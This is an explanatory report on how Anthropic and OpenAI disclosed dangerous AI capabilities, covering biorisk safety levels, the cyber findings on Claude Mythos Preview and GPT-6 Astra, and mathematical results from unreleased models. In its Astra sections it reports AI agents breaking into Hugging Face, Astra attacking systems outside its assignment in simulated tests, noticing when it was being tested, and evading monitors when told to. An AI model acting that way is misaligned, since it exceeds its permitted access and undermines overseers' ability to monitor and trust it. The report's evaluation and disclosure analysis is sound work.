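An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, since the board has to approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to the next level.

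Lovely was right about the content of the promise. Under the May 2025 policy, a model would need ASL-4 protections for biology if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The policy did not set out the tests and left the details of the safeguards to a future update.

The charge of secrecy is weaker. In a changelog entry dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic said it had decided not to keep its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. It said that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into neat levels, so the commitment would add needless complexity. The entry was public 52 days before the release of Opus 4, although few people read changelogs. Lovely updated the article to acknowledge that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change.

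The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic had already warned by the end of March that models needing ASL-3 might arrive soon, and it withdrew the promise just before it would have had to keep it. It broke no rule that was in force in May, but a commitment that a company can remove as the deadline approaches gives the public little assurance. Anthropic later rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

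Another possibility, raised by a reader of Lovely's article, is that the promise did not yet apply because Anthropic had only treated Opus 4 as if it needed ASL-3 and had never "reached" it. This is a weakness of precautionary designations. If a duty applies only when a model has definitely crossed a threshold, a company can avoid the duty by leaving the question open. Anthropic's rule for safeguards did not have this gap, because it applied equally when the company was unsure.

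Another commenter said Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before the release. The policy that took effect on 14 May did exclude "sophisticated" insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic defined them as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. They would be among those best placed to steal a model.

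### OpenAI's forecast and ChatGPT agent

Four weeks after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI made a broader and vaguer statement. On 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach the High level in biology, meaning that they could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI added that its current models, such as o3, were still below that level.

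OpenAI's forecast was about a class of models, and the company did not name a model, give a date or publish any supporting scores. Outsiders therefore had nothing to check, and the forecast could hardly be proved wrong, since "upcoming" had no time limit. OpenAI had already given a similar warning in its deep research system card in February.

The designation of ChatGPT agent on 17 July was a finding about one model, though a precautionary one. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to apply the safeguards for its High capability level. It followed the same reasoning with Astra in August 2026.

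The forecast came 29 days before the release of ChatGPT agent, so the public knew for that long that some High model was on the way. OpenAI gave no advance notice of the finding itself, because it announced the designation and released the product on the same day.

OpenAI may have known more in June than it disclosed. It tested its models during training, as it did with o3, so it probably had some results for ChatGPT agent four weeks before the release. If those results already pointed towards High capability, OpenAI chose to publish a general forecast when it could have announced a specific finding.

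Even a vague forecast can be useful, because many defences against biological attack work the same way whichever model the attacker uses. OpenAI called for stronger screening of DNA orders and earlier detection of new pathogens, and it invited government researchers and non-profit groups to a biodefence summit in July. It also told users that its models would withhold detailed laboratory instructions from the general public, which gave customers some notice that the next models might refuse more of their questions.

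According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework requires security controls for any model rated High in biology, and protections against misuse if people outside the company can use it. OpenAI's promise to publish test results for major deployments applied to ChatGPT agent in July, but it did not require the forecast in June. The forecast was therefore more voluntary, but it gave the public much less information.

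### Did the models really help novices?

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use biological weapons was "not yet empirically established". It did not think anyone could reliably quantify the risk.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight developers for Epoch AI three weeks after the release of Opus 4. It found that a low score on the usual tests is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret. By then, AI models had passed the expert level on most of the published tests, and nobody knew how much that meant in a real laboratory.

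Ho and Berg also criticised the lack of detail about Anthropic's uplift trial. The unassisted group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale ends at 100%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or explained where its limits came from. Ho and Berg doubted that revealing the test's maximum score would help a terrorist, though some secrecy about biological weapons is reasonable.

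Sceptics of the risk have a more basic objection, that making a pathogen is harder than writing a plan for one. It takes manual skill learned at the bench and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and difficult to acquire unnoticed. Written tests measure little of this. Ho and Berg thought the sceptics had a point but might be overstating the importance of manual skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 because the tests could not rule out the danger.

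Differences in testing also make it hard to compare the two companies' decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4 in general, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's trial. Anthropic may have declared a risk first partly because it had tested more thoroughly.

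In 2026, the research organisation Active Site reported stronger evidence from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, about 150 novices attempted a series of harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

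The trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into capable virologists. Anthropic had found a large gain in its two-day planning exercise, so better plans may not lead to much more success in the lab.

The trial has limits, some of which Ho and Berg had foreseen for any such study. The organisers supplied the laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, so the results could exaggerate the danger. They could also understate it, because an attacker might be more determined than a volunteer and spend far longer on the work. The models tested are now out of date, and the result may not hold for those of 2026. Only a handful of people in each group finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest increase in the number who succeed. Even a modest increase would matter a great deal for a weapon that one person could use to start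 a pandemic.

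## How did the cyber findings on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra become public?

The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into software, on 26 March 2026, when Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left where anyone could find it. Anthropic made its own announcement 12 days later. OpenAI disclosed its finding on GPT-6 Astra more quickly. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that the model might be capable of the most serious class of cyberattack in its safety framework, and it told the public the next day, 27 days before the release began.

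Both findings concern the ability to find flaws in software and write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's makers don't yet know about and so can't have fixed. Defenders need this ability as much as attackers do, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. A developer can therefore warn people about such a model and also let defenders use it first.

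### The first High designation in cybersecurity

OpenAI's models improved quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports a success rate of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for a newer model that November. The company wrote that it was now planning as though each new model could reach a "High" level of cybersecurity capability.

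On 23 January 2026 Altman made a firmer forecast. "We are going to reach the Cybersecurity High level on our preparedness framework soon," he wrote on X, as reproduced in VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement*. He linked it to a series of launches for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, starting the following week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, Altman said OpenAI would first restrict what people could do with the models and later put more effort into helping people fix flaws.

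OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, 13 days after the post. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company reached its decision. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required the skills to discover advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to do damage at scale without detection. It tested models for each of these three skills against a preset score, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests.

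GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the consistency required for a High rating, but it scored 87% on the test for that skill, close to its successor's 90%. OpenAI considered the three tests necessary but not sufficient because none included an active defender, so it treated the successor as High without being certain that it was. Altman was less careful on release day, when Fortune (2026) quoted him calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

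### The leak of the Mythos draft

Anthropic kept the files for its website in a system that made uploads public by default. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found and reviewed the files. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on 26 March. Anthropic closed public access, blamed "human error", and described the files as early drafts.

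One file was a draft blog post about a new model called Claude Mythos, described in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, which was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It expected a wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could fix them, so it planned to give early access to organisations that could use Claude Mythos to strengthen their own software.

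Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that the model existed and that a small group of customers was testing it. A spokesperson called the model "a step change" and said the company was being deliberate about how to release it. The statement listed reasoning, coding and cybersecurity as areas of progress, but the parts that Fortune quoted did not repeat the draft's warning about attackers. For the next 12 days, the public knew about the danger mainly from a draft that Anthropic had not meant to publish yet.

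### The April announcement and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It claimed the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the main results from Anthropic's technical write-up. In one experiment, Anthropic's models tried to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

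Willison checked one claim himself. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said the model had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system, that let an attacker crash any server running it. Willison found a matching fix, dated 25 March, in OpenBSD's public records, and the surrounding code was about 27 years old. The public could not check most of the thousands of other flaws, because a list of unfixed ones would help attackers.

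Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never issued one for a model it was not selling commercially.

Anthropic gave restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) limited cloud access to a list of approved organisations, which AWS would contact itself.

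Anthropic widened the programme in early June to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic had already said it hoped to offer models of this class to all its customers soon, once it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It developed the Fable models to offer Mythos-level ability to everyone, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without the same limits. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos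 5 later became unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results within two weeks of the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

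AISI also has a simulated company network for testing attacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second network that included industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

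AISI's test networks are easier to attack than most real ones because they have no staff watching for intruders and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. The results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance over earlier models, but AISI did not try to verify the claim that the model had found thousands of zero-days.

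By early May, AISI had found similar ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, slightly below the 73% AISI had first published for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's model was "far ahead" of all others in March, its lead was brief. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both models significantly outperformed AISI's February trend, in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete doubled every 4.7 months.

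### Did the leak force Anthropic's hand?

Anthropic almost certainly meant to announce Mythos Preview even without the leak. The leaked draft was laid out as a finished web page with a publication date, and it described the plan to let defenders use the model first. If Willison correctly identified the fix for Carlini's bug, Anthropic had also begun reporting flaws before Fortune called. Recruiting eleven large organisations to a joint project in 12 days would also have been hard.

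Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic spoke earlier or later than it had planned, because Fortune did not report the publication date in the draft. After 26 March, Anthropic could no longer keep the model secret, and it would have struggled to play down a danger that its own draft had described so strongly. The April announcement is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic would have followed its plan if it had had more reason to stay silent, such as a partner's objection or a rival's launch.

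After the leak, Anthropic chose to publish exploit counts, a long system card and the terms of Glasswing, though a short confirmation would have satisfied most reporters. It deserves credit for this detail, but not for the public's first 12 days of warning, which came from the leak.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can exploit zero-days in many hardened systems (those with extra protection against attack) without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In its notice of 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra met this standard. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, had reached only High. OpenAI gave the news to Axios first, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the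 administration that it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI published its evidence in stages.

| Date | Announcement | Evidence of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | A statement that tests and expert assessments showed significant advances |
| 18 August | Two-week pause in some training; largest run still on hold | None |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Test scores, two zero-days, successful attacks on a browser and an operating system |
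| 3 September | Release begins | Full system card, with results from outside testers |

In August, OpenAI gave no scores and did not name its tests or experts. It also did not say which part of the definition worried it or when it had meant to release the model. Ali (2026) pointed out the gap two days later in *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private*. Some of this secrecy was reasonable, since the evaluations were only days old and OpenAI was still running more. But a score does not help anyone attack a computer, so safety alone cannot explain why OpenAI withheld the figures it already had.

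Ball and Kokotajlo had asked only for disclosure that a capability had been found, not for scores. The August notice was very close to their proposal and went further in one way, since OpenAI issued it while still unsure.

On 1 September OpenAI published much of the remaining detail. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and found and exploited two zero-days while taking it.

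Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The experts supervised but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the public version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI has not named either product because users may still be running unpatched copies.

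### How much work did OpenAI pause?

OpenAI's 2025 framework called for it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and some training and testing continued. It was not yet calling Astra Critical on the day of the notice. By the time it did, on 1 September, it had written the new requirements and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The precautionary designation gave OpenAI time to prepare, but it also meant that OpenAI never had a confirmed Critical model without safeguards, so the rule requiring a halt never clearly applied.

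The better-known pause had more than one cause. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited both Astra and the July incident in which its AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the incident and that it had used the time to make its training systems more secure. The pause shows that OpenAI would accept a delay for safety, but it's hard to say how much of that delay the Astra finding caused. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

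### What the early notice made possible

OpenAI made its precautionary announcement 27 days before the release began. If it had waited until it confirmed the designation on 1 September, the public would have had only two days' warning.

OpenAI used the time partly for outside testing. In August it promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations, and the system card included results from several of them. The security company Irregular ran 226 challenges on real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. It solved none of the hardest challenges and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Apollo Research had only three days to look for deception and sabotage, and said the low rates of misbehaviour it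 saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

OpenAI could have arranged these tests without telling the public. Publishing the notice let outsiders see whether the promised tests took place, and let journalists and politicians ask about them before the model went on sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether the slowdown would survive commercial pressure. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, posted an article that discussed the notice alongside the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposal in Congress.

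OpenAI's notice was less useful to people who maintain software. They learned that a dangerous model was coming, but they could not use it to look for flaws, and OpenAI did not say which kinds of system were most exposed. They could only take general precautions sooner, such as installing updates promptly and tightening access. OpenAI told software makers directly about the flaws Astra found in their products, and it could have done so without a public announcement. Glasswing was much more useful to defenders because its members could run Mythos Preview on their own code.

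OpenAI also restricted access in September, at first giving only a small group of testers Astra's full cyber abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the others. The version for ordinary customers can review and repair code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI conceded these refusals would block some legitimate defensive work.

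### Outside tests of Astra's behaviour

On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems when it should have been solving a hard task, while Sol had done so in 56% of runs.

Before the release, AISI ran simulated cyber exercises in which Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment. It did so in about 12% of runs when its instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 0.4% when they forbade it. No real system was at risk, and Astra often identified the exercises as possible simulations, so it might behave differently outside one. OpenAI included these findings in the system card, but Gooding noticed that it left them out of the launch announcement.

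On 28 September AISI published a new evaluation, again in simulation, in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. This conflicts with the impression OpenAI gave at the start of the month. Both results can be correct because the two sets of tests put the model in different situations, but customers who read only OpenAI's summary would have expected a model that stays within its limits.

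OpenAI had admitted other weaknesses itself. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, warned that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the model could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. Six days later, OpenAI revised the section on alignment. The change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

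### The two cases compared

| Question | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How long had the developer known? | At least 13 days before 7 April, if the OpenBSD repair is the right one | One day from the conclusion, a few more from the first evidence |
| How much warning did the public get? | 63 days from the announcement to Fable 5, or 75 from the leak; no general release of Mythos Preview itself | 27 days |
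| What did the developer disclose? | Detailed results at once | The bare finding at first, detailed results after 25 days |
| Who could check it? | AISI and the Glasswing members | AISI, Irregular and Apollo, with results from release day |
| What obliged the developer to speak? | A leak had already revealed the main point | No promise to publish before release, but strong outside pressure |

OpenAI went public faster. Anthropic gave the public more evidence on the day of its announcement, but it had also had longer to prepare. The 13 days are a minimum, because someone had to find and report the OpenBSD bug before the repair could appear, and Anthropic has not said when it first recognised how capable the model was.

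The last question is the hardest to answer for both companies. Anthropic's safety policy, at least in its July 2026 version, has no threshold for cyberattack, so the company's own rules probably did not require it to declare anything in April. OpenAI had a threshold, but its promise to publish test results did not cover a model still in development.

OpenAI would still have found it difficult to stay silent. The Hugging Face incident had drawn attention to its security. In the same week as the notice, OpenAI staff told a cybersecurity conference that the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security, and the Trump administration briefed companies on a plan to evaluate models before release. A delay to OpenAI's next flagship model would have raised questions, and the easiest way to answer them was to tell the truth. OpenAI was not obliged to publish the notice and could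 have waited a few weeks, but publishing had fewer downsides in August 2026 than it would have had a year earlier.

### Were the warnings marketing?

Willison raised this suspicion on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, writing that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz". He added that he expected the caution to be justified this time. Both companies had something to sell. Anthropic's leaked files included plans for a retreat at an English country house where the heads of large European companies would try out unreleased Claude abilities, and several Glasswing members are the kind of large business Anthropic wants as customers. According to Forlini, OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

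Rivals can also use a warning to their own advantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. About a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI offered vetted experts its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* attributed this to growing competition between the two companies.

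A warning is more believable if the company gives something up to make it. Anthropic kept its best model from most customers for two months, but it may have given up fewer sales than it seemed, because it had written in the leaked draft that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. The $100 million in credits pays for Anthropic's own product, so it costs the company less than $100 million and may win it customers. The $4 million in donations was the only money plainly spent on other people's work.

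OpenAI's costs are easier to see, though it has not published a total. It said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. OpenAI would have needed some of these measures anyway after the Hugging Face incident. It also released Astra some weeks late and withheld abilities that security companies would have paid for. It promised $1 billion to subsidise access for defenders such as utilities and community banks, which is generous but, like Anthropic's credits, also brings new users to its own product.

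The independent tests are better evidence than the costs that the warnings were more than advertising. AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete an attack that no earlier model had completed, and Irregular found that Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Irregular was less independent than AISI, since it carried out its tests with OpenAI and thanked the company for its cooperation, but it still published the results that were unfavourable to the claim.

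The tests also show that some of the companies' language went further than the public evidence. Anthropic's lead over its rivals was short. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert-led successes it has described involved one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have further evidence that would be unsafe to publish. Outsiders can judge better once the makers have fixed the flaws and OpenAI can name the products.

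## What have companies disclosed about research done by models they had not released?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have announced mathematical results from models that the public could not use. In July 2025 these were solutions to competition problems for school students. By November 2026 they included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published figures on how much their models contribute to AI research, and OpenAI released data on its training progress that companies normally keep secret.

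### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025 OpenAI said an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI ran the test itself under the contest's rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former medallists graded the answers. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also solved five problems. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, so its result had a stronger independent check than OpenAI's.

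Google DeepMind said it would give its model to selected testers, including mathematicians, before offering it to subscribers. OpenAI also planned to let mathematicians test its model, but The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that the company did not expect the main improvements to reach commercial models for several months. One OpenAI researcher, quoted by Willison, wrote that people at a frontier company usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else". The researcher called this result an exception because it was new even to many OpenAI staff.

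Olympiad problems have known answers, but when a model solves an open problem, someone also has to check that the solution is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

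OpenAI's next test avoided that problem by using First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had solved them but had not published the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten that February. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first claimed six likely solutions and then reduced the number to five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the attempts as a "chaotic sprint" with human prompting that broke the rules.

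In May 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, and mathematicians soon published papers building on the result. On 1 August, 33 days before OpenAI began releasing Astra, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a result relevant to cryptography. The model produced the arguments, and people used it to write them up. It then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 4 August, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) reported that independent review was still pending.

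### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it. The institute said the problem had "apparently" been solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. In November AFP's *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* still described the Navier–Stokes proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted.

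The announcement also started a dispute over credit. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising the company for publishing hastily.

Later in September OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which ones. Mathematicians could not begin checking the results until 6 October, when the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

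OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

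Checking the rest will take time, partly because some of the papers are very hard to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

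OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel it had helped set up, about the release. The panel wanted companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used for each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published an average computing cost, the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. But it did not name the model, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. The panel did not endorse the results. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the panel had also objected to the practice of testing closed models on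 open problems.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional written proof. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he made the discovery late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing it. Anthropic was about to go public, and Alpöge published the day after it did. The reporting lag was therefore five days, one of the few that outsiders can calculate.

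Alpöge did not at first say which version of Claude he used. Later reports, including International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), identified it as an internal version. Anthropic declined to comment on the day, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. The public therefore learned what the model could do from an employee's website.

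Outsiders checked the proof within a day. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. People still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem and adds no hidden assumptions. On 21 November, both the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the result.

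The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he has also proved a more general version. By early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet.

### What a checked proof leaves out

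| Result | Latest verification status | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad answers, July 2025 | Graded by former medallists (OpenAI) and the contest's coordinators (Google DeepMind) | Cost and training methods |
| Astra's ten results, August 2026 | Lean proof for each; independent review pending on 4 August | How many other problems Astra failed to solve |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Apparently correct but not fully vetted in November | How far the model relied on other people's unpublished ideas |
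| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Three withdrawn, 14 revised; about 42% of main results in Lean by late November | Which problems the model failed to solve, and with what prompts |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Lean proof certified; prize undecided in early December | How Alpöge and Claude divided the work |

The number of attempts a model needed and the amount of expert help it had don't affect whether its proof is correct, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the model can do. A capability is something a model can do repeatedly, at a known cost and with a known amount of help, and one success doesn't establish any of these.

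When OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems Astra had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI disclosed more in October. If each of the 372 families answers one of the roughly 4,000 problems, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failed attempts too, which would show whether the model was weak in particular fields or had mostly solved the easier problems.

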